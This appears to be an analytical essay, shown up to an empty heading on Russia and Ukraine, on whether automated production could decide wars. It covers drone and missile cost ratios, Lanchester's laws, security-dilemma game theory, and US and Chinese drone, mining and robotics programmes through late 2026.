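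Some commentators say the coalition wasted Patriots on drones, and RUSI's contributors mention eight fired at a single drone. CSIS finds that American crews rarely used Patriots this way, though it says the Gulf states may have done so early on. The two accounts are compatible, since RUSI's covers the whole coalition, but they suggest different remedies. Training would save many missiles if crews were firing carelessly, but only more production would help if they were firing at ballistic missiles, for which CSIS sees no good alternative to Patriot and THAAD.

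Attackers can improve their side of the ratio too. In the first days, American forces relied heavily on long-range missiles. Once they had destroyed much of Iran's air defence, aircraft could fly close enough to drop guided bombs. A JASSM missile costs $2.6 million and a bomb with a guidance kit less than $100,000, and both deliver 1,000 pounds with similar accuracy. Beating the air defences made each strike about 26 times cheaper, a larger gain than doubling output every year for four years.

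### A two-year head start

Binder writes that a two-year head start in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production. That is true of the leader's production rate at the end of the two years, but the arsenal it has built by then is less than four times its rival's.

Take two states that each make 1.2 million drones a year. One of them begins to double its rate every year, and the other stands still. Over *T* years the first builds

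1.2 million × (2ᵀ − 1) ÷ 0.693

which comes to 5.2 million after two years, against 2.4 million for its rival. Its factories are working four times as fast, but it has built only 2.2 times as many drones.

To estimate an outcome from such totals, military analysts often begin with two laws that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out during the First World War. The two forces here, *A* and *B*, are assumed to have equally good weapons.

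The linear law describes a series of duels, in which each weapon can fight only one opponent at a time. Both sides lose weapons at the same rate, so *A* − *B* never changes. If the states in the example fought until one had no drones left, the larger would lose 2.4 million and keep 2.8 million, or 54 per cent of its original force.

Under the square law, every weapon can fire at any opponent that is still in action. The larger side then has more shooters and its fire falls on fewer targets. Each side's losses depend on how many weapons the other has left:

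d*A*/d*t* = −*kB*  and  d*B*/d*t* = −*kA*

Here *k* is the rate at which one weapon destroys others. In this case *A*² − *B*² stays constant, and the larger side keeps √(5.2² − 2.4²) = 4.6 million drones, or 89 per cent of its force. It destroys the same enemy force with about a quarter of the losses.

| Length of head start | Production rates | Totals built | Larger side keeps, linear law | Larger side keeps, square law |
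|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2 to 1 | 1.4 to 1 | 31% | 72% |
| 2 years | 4 to 1 | 2.2 to 1 | 54% | 89% |
| 3 years | 8 to 1 | 3.4 to 1 | 70% | 95% |

Better weapons can make up for smaller numbers. After two years, the smaller side would need drones 2.2 times as effective as its opponent's to fight to a draw under the linear law, and 4.7 times as effective under the square law.

A drone that destroys itself on impact can destroy at most one opponent. Fights between attack drones and interceptor drones are therefore closer to the linear law. Outnumbering the enemy helps an arsenal of these drones less than it helps a fleet of reusable aircraft. Many attack drones never meet another drone, because their operators send them against trucks and power stations.

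In Lanchester's equations, both forces are also within range of each other from the start, and nobody hides, retreats, runs out of fuel or receives reinforcements. Analysts have fitted the square law quite closely to a few battles, such as Iwo Jima, but neither law is a reliable guide to battles in general.

The totals assume that a drone built two years ago is as good as one built yesterday, which is doubtful. If designs go out of date after six months, only the last half-year's production counts, and the leader has about 2 million usable drones against 600,000, or 3.4 to 1. Rapid obsolescence brings the ratio of arsenals closer to the ratio of production rates, so it favours whichever state is producing faster when the war starts. On the other hand, the example assumes the leader's economy is already doubling every year, and the first doubling would probably take several years.

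### Whether numbers decide wars

In its opening attack, Iran fired more than 2,500 drones and missiles in four days against a strong defence. They caused casualties and extensive damage to bases, and the coalition lost the use of several valuable radars. Yet Park, in *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories*, finds that the attacks did not diminish American and coalition operations. Air defences stopped most of the drones and missiles, and Iran could not keep up its rate of fire while coalition aircraft were bombing it.

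This is weak evidence of what a larger industrial power could do, since Iran's economy is a small fraction of the size of its opponents'. The American campaign is a better test because the United States had far more industry, money and aircraft than Iran. According to White House figures cited by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, the 13,000 targets it struck before the ceasefire included 1,450 industrial sites. ABC News reported that the two countries were still trading fire five months after the war began. The United States could destroy what it aimed at without getting the political result it wanted.

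Range and warhead size limit what large numbers of drones can do. The small piloted drones that Ukraine makes by the million have a range of roughly 20 miles, so CSIS judged them useless against Iran. The LUCAS drone can fly about 500 miles, but its warhead weighs only 40 pounds. Twenty-five of them carry as much explosive as one JASSM missile for a third of the price, but 25 small explosions may fail to break through a bunker roof that one large explosion would penetrate. Mountains and tunnels also protect a defender from cheap drones, however many arrive.

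Weapons also have to reach the fight. Warships cannot yet reload Tomahawks at sea, so they have to return to port. The thousand or so that the Navy fired may have been nearly all it had in the region, even though about 2,000 more existed elsewhere. Moving and operating a larger arsenal also takes fuel, and the Senate committee's bill already includes $1.7 billion to cover a shortfall in the Pentagon's fuel budget.

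Training affects how many weapons a force needs. In its campaign against the Houthis, the armed movement that attacked shipping in the Red Sea, the US Navy at first used hundreds of its expensive Standard Missiles. It used fewer as crews became better at shooting down drones and missiles with cheaper weapons, according to CSIS. In electronic warfare, extra drones may not help, because a jammer that defeats one drone defeats every other drone with the same radio.

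An enemy can also attack the factories. If output doubled every year, bombing spread evenly across the economy would have to destroy half of all industrial capacity each year just to keep output level. A competent enemy would instead target bottlenecks, such as the only explosives factory, the few big transformers or the plant that makes the chips. Ukraine can disperse its drone workshops, but a refinery or a chip plant is hard to disperse.

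Binder would reply to most of these limits that an automated economy could outproduce its rivals in every kind of weapon. A state short of long-range missiles, tankers or reloading ships could have its robots build them, along with more air defences for the factories. This is a good reply where the shortage comes from too few workers or machines. A state could largely solve problems of range and transport by building bigger missiles and more ships and aircraft.

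Automated production gives a country an advantage in war only if automation reaches the whole economy. A country with robot drone factories and an ordinary explosives plant would have millions of airframes but no more warheads than before. Long lead times would also delay the scarce weapons. If the economy doubled every year and a missile still took 34 months to build, the missiles arriving today would have been ordered when the economy was one-seventh its current size. More factories would shorten the part of those 34 months spent queueing, but testing a new weapon properly would still take time.

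War requires some things that factories cannot make, such as combat experience and an ally's permission to use its airfields. Park thinks combat experience may help to deter China while American stocks recover. A larger arsenal also cannot safely force an enemy to surrender if that enemy has nuclear weapons and believes it is about to lose.

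## Why governments would build such systems

No government has said it wants a military in which machines do all the work. People who expect one anyway point to incentives that already push governments to automate some of that work. Some of these incentives would disappear once robots had replaced infantry or foreign suppliers, while others would remain until machines had replaced every worker and soldier.

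### Fear that a rival builds first

States have no higher authority to protect them. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) conclude that each state will try to preserve its relative strength even if it has no wish to dominate others. An automated economy would worsen this problem, because a rival's economic growth would be threatening even before the rival built more weapons. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, told Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours that the United States and China would each worry about the other letting AI build weapons and robots first, then winning wars or even dismantling nuclear deterrence.

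American officials already talk this way about AI in general. The Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, headed its January strategy memo "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance". In it, Secretary Pete Hegseth called military AI a race and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", according to Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*. Alignment means getting an AI system to do what its makers intend. Hegseth was writing about bringing AI into the armed forces, a much smaller step than automating mines and steelworks.

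Wars elsewhere sustain the fear by showing what new weapons can do. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, judge that such wars are likely to speed up military AI competition and describe China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as already sharing what they learn. Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, notes that Russia and Ukraine both rapidly increased drone production while international talks on governing such weapons continued. The drone example is weak evidence about a peacetime race, because countries at war with each other have far less reason to hold back.

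### Too few workers and soldiers

In a RUSI commentary, Urbanski calls fighting machines a "demographic necessity" for China, Russia and Germany, and writes that China's population will shrink by 250 million by 2050 and its workforce by at least a quarter. The population figure is high compared with the United Nations' 2024 projection that China would lose 204 million people by 2054.

The fall in the workforce is also slower than it sounds. To keep output level with a quarter fewer workers, each worker has to produce a third more, which takes productivity growth of about 1.2 per cent a year. Chinese productivity has grown faster than that for decades without AGI. China would still need many robots. If its factory workforce of roughly 120 million shrank by a quarter, 1.25 million workers would leave each year, about 3.5 for every robot the country installed in 2025.

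The shortage of soldiers is more pressing in some countries than in others. Russia's population was already declining when it invaded Ukraine, and Urbanski puts its dead and wounded since then at roughly 1.4 million. Germany needs 260,000 soldiers to meet its NATO target, can barely find enough volunteers, and has passed legislation preparing for a possible return to conscription. The target is about 0.3 per cent of its population, so the problem is more a lack of willing recruits than a lack of people. China has about two million people in its armed forces and would have plenty of potential recruits even with a much smaller workforce.

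A government short of volunteers can raise pay, conscript or buy machines, and machines look most attractive where voters strongly oppose conscription. Kempkey and colleagues find the case for replacing people with AI strongest in long conflicts that have strained a country's manpower, which describes Ukraine and Russia better than China. A shortage of soldiers does not give a defence ministry a reason to automate industries such as copper mining.

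### Casualties and foreign suppliers

A government that loses robots instead of soldiers still loses money, but it keeps more of its support at home. The political scientist John Mueller found in the 1970s that American support for the Korean and Vietnam wars fell by about 15 percentage points with every tenfold rise in American casualties. If that pattern holds, cutting casualties from 1,000 to 100 preserves as much support as cutting them from 100,000 to 10,000, so governments would have reason to keep removing people from the front even after losses had become small.

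Casualties probably give democracies a stronger reason than autocracies to automate the fighting. Russia's government has carried on through losses that few elected leaders could survive politically. Casualties give neither kind of government much reason to automate factories, where few workers die unless the enemy bombs them.

Dependence on foreign suppliers gives governments a reason to automate factories. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that at a decisive moment China could withhold drone and robot parts from the many states that rely on them. They also write that many analysts see at least a one-in-ten chance that, within a decade, China will invade Taiwan, which makes the most advanced AI chips. Producing these goods at home is expensive where wages are high, and robots would reduce that added cost.

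Wages are only part of the cost, however. By Urbanski's figures, the parts and materials for a Western humanoid robot cost nearly three times as much as for a Chinese one. A government that wanted real independence from China would have to pay for magnet plants, refineries and mines as well as assembly lines. But it could staff all of them with people, or buy from an ally that did, and be just as independent.

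### Profit

Companies would build much of the civilian half of the system without any military reason. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of a person who costs $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. The calculation omits electricity, repairs and computing, but the margin for error is wide. A robot that worked one ordinary shift at half a person's speed would still pay for itself in about a year. Davidson and Hadshar of Forethought write that cheap physical labour could also give everyone the material comfort that only the wealthiest have now.

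Governments can put such an industry to military use because robots and drones share motors, batteries and sensors. China uses incentives, certificates and procurement platforms to turn technology firms, including the robot maker Unitree, into military suppliers, according to an analysis that Urbanski cites. In February 2026 a state-linked Chinese company showed a robot dog carrying four anti-tank missiles at an arms fair in Riyadh.

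Urbanski also repeats an estimate that China's civilian drone factories could produce nearly a billion armed drones a year if ordered to. That is about 250 times as many as Ukraine built in 2025. Arming them would require about a billion warheads, which civilian drone factories do not make.

American planners also count on private industry. GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* reports that Hegseth, in his memo, credits commercial AI innovation with driving the military race. But profit alone would leave gaps in automation, because a company stops automating when a person can do the remaining task more cheaply, and no civilian customer pays for automated target selection.

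### Forces that need no soldiers

Governments have always needed citizens to pay taxes and to fight, and Binder argues that this need has supported political accountability. A ruler with an automated economy and army would not need them for either, much as some rulers with oil revenue can already ignore their people. Tom Davidson says in an 80,000 Hours interview that industrialisation gave an advantage to countries with free and educated populations, and that AI could reverse this.

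Soldiers can also refuse orders. In August 1991 Soviet special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. A ruler who feared a repeat would want machines at every post, since even a few human technicians could disable the system.

No leader has given this as a reason for buying robots, but a leader with this motive would be unlikely to admit it. A ruler who relied on these machines would also depend on whoever controlled their software.

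### The security dilemma as a game

In a security dilemma, one state's steps for its own safety make others less safe, so they respond in kind. Dasdan explains that the political scientist Robert Jervis analysed this problem in 1978 as two different games. Suppose two states each choose whether to build an automated military. With illustrative numbers, a state's payoffs are:

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
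|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 3 | 4 |
| It builds alone | 4 | 3 |
| Both build | 2 | 2 |
| It restrains alone | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, building is the dominant choice because it gives a state a higher payoff whatever its rival does. Building yields 4 rather than 3 if the rival holds back, and 2 rather than 0 if the rival builds. Both states therefore build and get 2, although each would get 3 if both held back.

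In the trust dilemma, a state wants to restrain if its rival does and to build if its rival builds. If it thinks the rival will restrain with probability *p*, restraint is worth 4*p* on average and building is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). It restrains if

4*p* ≥ 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* ≥ 2/3

For other payoffs, the trust a state needs is

*L* ÷ (*L* + *G*)

Here *L* is what the state loses by restraining instead of building when its rival builds, and *G* is what it gains by restraining instead of building when its rival restrains. In the example, *L* is 2 and *G* is 1. If restraining while the rival built meant being conquered, with a payoff of −6, *L* would be 8 and the state would have to be 89 per cent sure that its rival would restrain.

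Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly everything, is a trust dilemma. They reason that building it might start a war, produce an AI that nobody controls or upset the builder's own political system, so the United States and China should both prefer that neither builds it. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, likewise argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

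Their argument applies only partly to factories. A drone plant run by robots poses little danger of this kind to its owner, but automating every stage probably requires AGI, which would bring some of the same danger. If that danger lowered a state's payoff for building by one point, whether or not its rival also built, the trust the state needed to refrain from building would fall from two-thirds to one-third.

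Restraint also depends on how quickly a secret lead grows. Suppose a state takes a year to discover that an equally large rival is cheating. If the rival's output doubles every year, it will have built about 1.4 times as many new weapons as the state, which can still respond. If output doubles every month, the state will be hopelessly behind. Restraint is therefore more feasible at Binder's growth rates than at Shulman's.

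Cheating would also be easier to detect in heavy industry than in software. Kokotajlo worries about a hidden data centre running self-improving AI, whereas satellite pictures show new steelworks and power stations, but not whether a robot factory is going to make tractors or missiles. Sabotage could also reduce the gain from cheating. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to sabotage any AI project that might give one state lasting dominance.

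Profit raises the payoff from building. If prosperity added 3 points to a state's payoff whenever it built, a state in the trust dilemma would get 6 for building alone and 5 if both built, compared with 4 for mutual restraint. Governments would then automate their economies even if they feared no one. They might still agree to limit weapons, but each would know how quickly the other's robot industry could make more of them.

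States can sometimes cooperate even in a prisoner's dilemma if they play it repeatedly. Suppose each threatens to respond to the other's first violation by building in every later round. With the payoffs in the table, restraint holds if both value the next round at least half as much as the present one. Rapid growth undermines the threat, because a violator that gets far enough ahead no longer has to fear what the other will build.

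### Near-inevitable production, a doomed ban and a contest in adoption

Hendrycks and colleagues think large-scale production of drones and robots will be "near-inevitable" for any state that wants to defend its position in future wars. Their claim is about quantity, and it could come true even if people assembled the drones by hand, as many do in Ukraine. They also want people to keep approving severe or escalatory attacks.

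Binder makes a stronger claim about full automation. He argues that even if the United States and China both agreed to a ban, they would have to keep robots and AI systems from every other country, and the temptation would never fade: "Someone would say yes." The trust model partly supports him. If five rivals decide independently, a state must be about 92 per cent sure that each will show restraint to be two-thirds sure that all five will.

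But a small country that broke the ban would need time to become dangerous. If it started with 1 per cent of a great power's industrial output and doubled its output every year, it would take between six and seven years to catch up, even if the great power's output did not grow. In that time, the great powers could stop it or abandon the ban themselves. Binder could therefore be right that a ban would fail, even if the country that broke it never got ahead.

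Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team behind the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, disputes that there is an arms race in spending. He told Rodriguez in October 2025 that AI took up roughly 1 per cent of the American defence budget, and that militaries were competing over which could adopt it best. In his view, working out how to use an invention matters more than having it first or having the best version. Britain introduced the tank in the First World War, for example, but Germany used it more systematically in the Second.

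The budget share is weak evidence, because private companies pay for most AI development and a drone programme's budget may not list software separately. Scharre's point about adoption is stronger. Hegseth's memo also lists adoption rates among the "decisive variables", while calling the contest a race.

Competition to adopt autonomous weapons can still create a security dilemma. Scharre cites Bob Work, a former deputy defence secretary, who asked how the United States would respond if its competitors' autonomous weapons made bad decisions but made them faster. Commanders might feel they had to copy such weapons even if they distrusted them. Scharre expects this pressure to build over decades and considers a total ban on autonomous weapons unrealistic. He adds that comparing swarming software is harder than counting a rival's tanks, so each side can more easily misjudge the other.

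If adoption decides wars, a state has less reason to rush into full automation, because it can wait and copy what works in other countries' wars. Waiting would be a mistake only if the leading state's economy grew too far ahead to catch in the meantime.

### Whether authoritarian states have an advantage

Authoritarian governments might expand their industry faster than democracies because they can reinvest a larger share of output and may be more willing to ignore environmental rules (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*). In the Forethought podcast episode *When will AI transform the physical world?*, MacAskill and Davidson discuss whether these states could lose the race to AGI and still achieve industrial dominance.

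An economy that got AGI later could catch up by reinvesting more of its output. Binder calculates that an automated economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months. If growth rises in proportion to investment, one reinvesting three-quarters would double about every 13 months. If both started at the same size but the one reinvesting more got AGI two years later, it would catch up about six years after the first began. With a six-month delay, it would catch up after about a year and a half.

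China has some of the necessary conditions. It invests about 40 per cent of its GDP, roughly twice the American share. According to Urbanski, it added around 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, compared with 51 in the United States and about 20 in Germany. Electricity generation grows relatively slowly in Binder's model, so this lead in new capacity may be China's most useful advantage. The lead is smaller when measured in electricity produced, because most of the new Chinese capacity was solar and wind, which on average produce far less than their rated power.

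These strengths may have little to do with China's form of government. Economists disagree about whether autocracy helps growth. Narita (2025) finds that democracy has slowed growth in this century, as measured by GDP and by night-time light, which governments cannot inflate in their statistics. The suggested reason is that many democracies have turned to populism and protectionism, which weaken trade and investment. Emissions and energy use also grew more slowly in democracies, as one would expect if they took environmental rules more seriously.

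Max Roser, the founder of Our World in Data, argues that some autocracies have grown fast because they were poor countries catching up with richer ones, and notes that the only rich autocracies live off fossil-fuel exports. The Cato Institute's *No, Autocracies Don't Make Economies Great* denies that development comes mainly from accumulating capital. Past growth is a poor guide for either side of this dispute. Cato's objection is reasonable when applied to claims about today's autocracies, but full automation would weaken it, because Binder's economy grows purely by accumulating machines.

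Voters and unions in democracies can slow automation. American dockworkers went on strike in 2024 for a total ban on automated gates, cranes and lorries. They did not get the ban, but they won protections against fully automated equipment, according to Transformer's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?*. But threatened democracies have let consumption fall to a much smaller share of output, as the United States did in the Second World War.

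An economy's starting size matters as well as its growth rate. Davidson (2025), in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, points out that the relevant unit is a trading bloc rather than a country, and that the United States and its allies together produce more than half of world output. An authoritarian bloc would therefore start smaller and have to grow faster for some time to catch up.

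### Full or partial automation

Pressure to replace the last factory workers would come late. If people still had to do one task in 20, even an economy that doubled every year would take more than four years to reach Binder's limit of 20-fold growth. Until then, a government that feared its rival would do better to build more of its existing robots. After that, the remaining workers would hold back growth, and a state that could replace them would pull ahead of one that could not.

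The pressure to automate targeting is strongest when time is short. Since at least the 1980s, warships have had automatic modes that shoot down incoming missiles, because a crew cannot respond quickly enough to several at once. Scharre notes that militaries have rarely used these modes in combat, but he expects drone swarms to create the same problem along an entire front. When officers have days to plan a strike, human approval adds almost no delay. Senior American officers say they want people to stay involved, although official policy does not require it.

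Most governments could therefore act on most of these incentives with a mixed system. Machines would act alone in missile defence, drone swarms and repetitive factory work, while people repaired the plants, armed the warheads and chose whom to fight. A ruler who feared his own soldiers would have reason to automate further even if no foreign rival did.

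## What governments are building now

Governments are spending heavily on drones and on software that finds targets, and less on the mines and factories that production depends on. The United States publishes more detail than any other country, but even there, outsiders can learn little about the arsenal from a budget request. The Pentagon has received only a small part of the drone money it wants, and American companies have been late delivering much smaller orders.

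### From Replicator to a $54.6 billion request

In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, promised that the Pentagon would field thousands of affordable drones within two years and learn to buy such weapons faster, under a programme called Replicator. Robertson (2025), in *The Pentagon's 'Replicator' drone bonanza faces an uncertain future*, traces the programme to worry about China's ability to build ships, submarines, missiles and drones at once. American companies made advanced drones but few of them, largely because the Pentagon was a picky customer that often took more than ten years to get from contract to delivery.

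Congress gave Replicator $200 million in March 2024, far less than Hicks had predicted (Albon, 2024, *Replicator gets $200 million in newly released defense spending bill*). In January 2025, senior officials told Robertson that the programme was on schedule. By the August 2025 deadline, the armed forces had received hundreds of drones rather than thousands.

The Trump administration replaced Replicator with the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), which received $225.9 million in fiscal 2026. For fiscal 2027 the Pentagon asked for $54.6 billion, about 242 times as much. This is apparently the largest one-year increase for any defence programme or office, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026).

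The request funds research and development rather than bulk purchases. According to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons*, acting comptroller Jules Hurst said DAWG's staff were working with companies to test drones and the software that coordinates them. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney added that research money can buy equipment, though usually not a large lot of one item. Smaller purchases suit weapons whose designs change every few weeks. Hurst also said that none of the more than $70 billion requested for drones and counter-drone weapons was for the industrial base, which has separate funding.

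### What Congress has approved

Only $1 billion of DAWG's request is in the ordinary defence budget. The other $53.6 billion depends on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill by simple majority. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG*, Hurst said reconciliation would give the Pentagon more time to spend the money. He also said the Pentagon wanted to use it for one-time increases and for technology that changes quickly.

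Congress has approved none of the increase. In June the House Appropriations Committee proposed $1 billion for DAWG (Insinna, 2026, *House appropriators release $1 trillion defense bill for FY27*). In November the Senate Appropriations Committee proposed an additional $3 billion. If the $3 billion is added to the $1 billion in the ordinary budget, DAWG would get about 7 per cent of what the Pentagon requested, but still nearly 18 times its own 2026 budget.

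Neither bill is law. A stopgap measure has frozen Pentagon spending levels until 11 December (Hadley, 2026, *Congress Passes Short-Term Funding, Putting DOD's $1.5T Budget on Hold*). At last year's rate, DAWG would receive about $45 million over the measure's ten weeks.

The reconciliation money looks unlikely to arrive. In June, Senate appropriators doubted that another reconciliation bill for defence would pass (Novelly, *'A terrible risk'*, 2026). In November, Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said that a $350 billion bill was "not going to happen" and that any smaller one would have to address the shortfall that operations in Venezuela and Iran had left in the defence budget (Newsroom America, *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill*, 2026).

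One-time money might do little to expand factory capacity, even if Congress approved it. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* argues that companies invest in new capacity only if they expect steady orders. It calls the Pentagon's plan to start multiyear missile contracts with one-time money "a contradiction in terms". It adds that the Pentagon had committed only half of the previous reconciliation money almost a year after Congress provided it. The objection to one-time money is stronger for production than for DAWG's research, because a company can write new drone software on a one-year contract but needs years of sales to pay for a motor plant.

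### Drones ordered and drones delivered

The Pentagon buys small attack drones in bulk through a separate effort, the $1.1 billion Drone Dominance Program (dpa-AFX, *War Department Buys 30000 Drones, Ordering 60,000 More*, 2026). Companies enter their drones in a contest called a Gauntlet, where soldiers fly and score them, and the winners receive orders. The Pentagon aims to acquire more than 200,000 drones by 2027 (Harper, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program*, 2026). The program's budget works out to at most $5,500 per drone.

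The first contest ended in March 2026. Its 11 winners had to deliver half their drones within two and a half months and the rest within four and a half. Officials spoke of about 30,000 drones from this round, but the programme's website listed orders for 22,320. *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* (Roblin, 2026) reports that by 25 August, more than five months after the contest, companies had delivered 13,440, or 60 per cent of the drones listed. Only three companies had completed their orders, and one had no recorded deliveries.

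According to Urbanski's RUSI commentary, companies had delivered fewer than 3,000 of the 22,320 drones by mid-2026, a much lower figure. That is plausible, because Neros, the most punctual supplier, finished its order of 2,400 only in early July. If Urbanski is right, companies delivered more than 10,000 drones in the next two months or so, which suggests that they were late but had learned to produce in quantity. But the August total includes some drones that the Pentagon had not yet accepted, including everything from three of the suppliers, which was still awaiting inspection.

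Roblin thinks the delays came mainly from a shortage of parts, in which case automating assembly would not have delivered these drones any sooner. American law bars the military from using many Chinese components, which Russian and Ukrainian manufacturers buy cheaply by the million. Motors, batteries, sensors, chips and speed controllers from permitted suppliers are scarce. Pentagon officials knew this when they designed the contest. The government is paying for the last stage of production, and officials hoped that large orders would persuade companies to make the parts.

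The drones have improved quickly. In the second contest, which ended in September, soldiers flew 23 designs from 19 companies. All 11 designs tested at long distance reached 15 kilometres, whereas only 24 per cent of drones in the first contest reached 10 kilometres. The Pentagon plans to buy about 60,000 drones from the winners. Together with the 30,000 from the first contest, that leaves more than 110,000 to order through the remaining contests. The final contest will probably not take place until the second half of 2027.

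Longer-range attack drones are arriving in much smaller numbers. In November the Pentagon announced that it had sent more than 25,000 uncrewed and counter-drone systems to Central Command during 2026, at a cost of about $782 million. Seapower's *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems to CENTCOM AOR* (2026) reproduces the announcement, which divides the deliveries as follows:

| | Delivered in 2026 |
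|---|---|
| Counter-drone systems | more than 24,000 |
| One-way attack drones | more than 1,300 |
| Uncrewed boats and submarines | more than 100 |

About 94 per cent of the total was for defence against drones. The announcement does not define a system, so an interceptor drone and a radar may each count as one. If each attack drone costs as much as a LUCAS drone, the attack drones account for only about $45 million of the spending. Russia fired about 1,300 Shaheds at Ukraine every nine or ten days in 2025.

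### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would put the U.S. military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star commander. Senators had proposed a similar command in June (Novelly, 2026, *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*). Hegseth wants the new command to "fuse procurement with operations at scale" (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Frontline units would work directly with engineers and companies and have more say over what to buy.

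The new arrangement would get battle results back to the factory faster. Today a unit that wants its drones changed must go through a purchasing system in Washington that can take years to alter an order. The arrangement would help less if a drone needed a part that no permitted supplier made.

The Autonomous Warfare Command does not exist yet, but a team called Project Agincourt has a year to prepare it, with a target date of 1 October 2027. The team is named after the English victory of 1415, in which archers with cheap longbows beat armoured knights. Vincent (2026) notes in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that France later won the Hundred Years' War.

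The team's leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, issued the memo on 30 November, and it became public on 2 December. They set three deadlines:

- By 4 December, they were to send guidance to the armed forces and direct them on career fields in robotics.
- By 31 December, they are to consult Congress about the powers the command would need.
- By 7 January 2027, the Pentagon is to send President Trump its choice of commander.

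Creating such a command requires an act of Congress. West and Strasiser write that if Congress does not act, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has. That might be enough to coordinate drone purchases, but it could not supply the money Congress has so far declined to approve.

### American stakes in mines, magnets and factories

The American government has also begun to buy stakes in mining companies, which it rarely did before 2025. In July of that year the Pentagon agreed to buy $400 million of shares in MP Materials, which runs the country's only large rare-earth mine, at Mountain Pass in California. It also guaranteed the company at least $110 a kilogram for its neodymium and praseodymium, the main rare earths in magnets, for ten years. That was nearly twice the market price. A previous owner of the mine went bankrupt in 2015 after prices fell, and private investors had reason to fear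 that cheap Chinese supply would push prices down again.

MP Materials plans to build a second magnet plant, which would raise its total capacity to about 10,000 tonnes a year. A small quadcopter uses only a few tens of grams of magnets, so this output would be enough for hundreds of millions of quadcopters. A humanoid robot may need 2 to 4 kilograms, so the same output would supply only 2.5 to 5 million robots, even if none went into cars or wind turbines. The plant could therefore end American drone makers' dependence on Chinese magnets long before it could support an industrial explosion.

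The Pentagon has made similar investments in other companies. In October 2025 it agreed to pay $35.6 million for a tenth of Trilogy Metals, which hopes to mine copper in Alaska. A month later its lending arm, the Office of Strategic Capital, agreed to lend $620 million to Vulcan Elements, a young magnet company. Breaking Defense reports that the Pentagon wants to expand the office's loan fund from $1.5 billion to nearly $20.2 billion in fiscal 2027. All but $216 million of that would come from the same reconciliation bill that would fund DAWG, and it is doubtful that the bill will pass. The House committee's bill provides just over $2.9 billion, to be shared between the office and other industrial programmes.

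A Senate panel has proposed limiting the Pentagon's direct investments, creating an oversight board and requiring regular briefings, according to *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon's use of ownership stakes in private companies* (Williams, 2026).

These investments are meant to secure supplies from outside China rather than automate mining. Factory funding is also general rather than specific to automation. The Senate committee's bill includes $924 million for companies that supply submarines and surface ships, partly to make their production more efficient. The Pentagon does pay directly for robotic manufacturing, but its contract with Machina for LUCAS airframes is worth $9 million, about one six-thousandth of DAWG's request.

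### China

China publishes its total defence budget but not its spending on drones, so outsiders have to piece together its drone programme from contracts, parades and industrial plans. In 2025, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined nearly 3,000 AI-related contract awards that the Chinese military had announced in 2023 and 2024. State-owned arms companies were still the largest suppliers, but most organizations that won more than one contract came from outside the traditional defence industry. This supports Urbanski's account of a state that steers civilian technology firms into military work. Because the military does not publish its secret contracts, the sample probably covers software and routine equipment better than new weapons.

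At a parade in Beijing on 3 September 2025, the Chinese military displayed separate formations of uncrewed land, sea and air weapons. They included four-legged robots, large uncrewed submarines and jet drones that could accompany piloted fighters. The parade showed that China had built these machines, but not how many it can make or how well they work. Chinese forces have not fought a war since 1979. Urbanski writes that China trains robots for combat in dedicated centres and might obtain battlefield data from Russia in exchange for components that Russia needs.

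China's government is more deeply involved in the early stages of production than the American government. It has merged most of the country's rare-earth producers into two state-controlled groups and sets quotas for how much they may mine. The quota for 2024 was 270,000 tonnes, about six times what Mountain Pass produced that year.

China also has official targets for replacing miners with machines. In 2024 its mine-safety regulator and six other agencies instructed the industry to have robots or other intelligent equipment do at least 30 per cent of the dangerous and heavy jobs in coal mines by 2026. They want mines to move towards operating with few or no people by 2030. The stated reason is safety, since many workers have died in Chinese mines. The document is about mining rather than arms, but the machines would work just as well in a war economy.

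In 2023, China's industry ministry set a goal of mass-producing humanoid robots by 2025. Chinese companies have come closer to that goal than companies elsewhere, although most of their robots still do little useful work. China also has public programmes for mining and uncrewed weapons. All three programmes are parts of the same production chain, but different agencies run them for different purposes.

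### Russia and Ukraine

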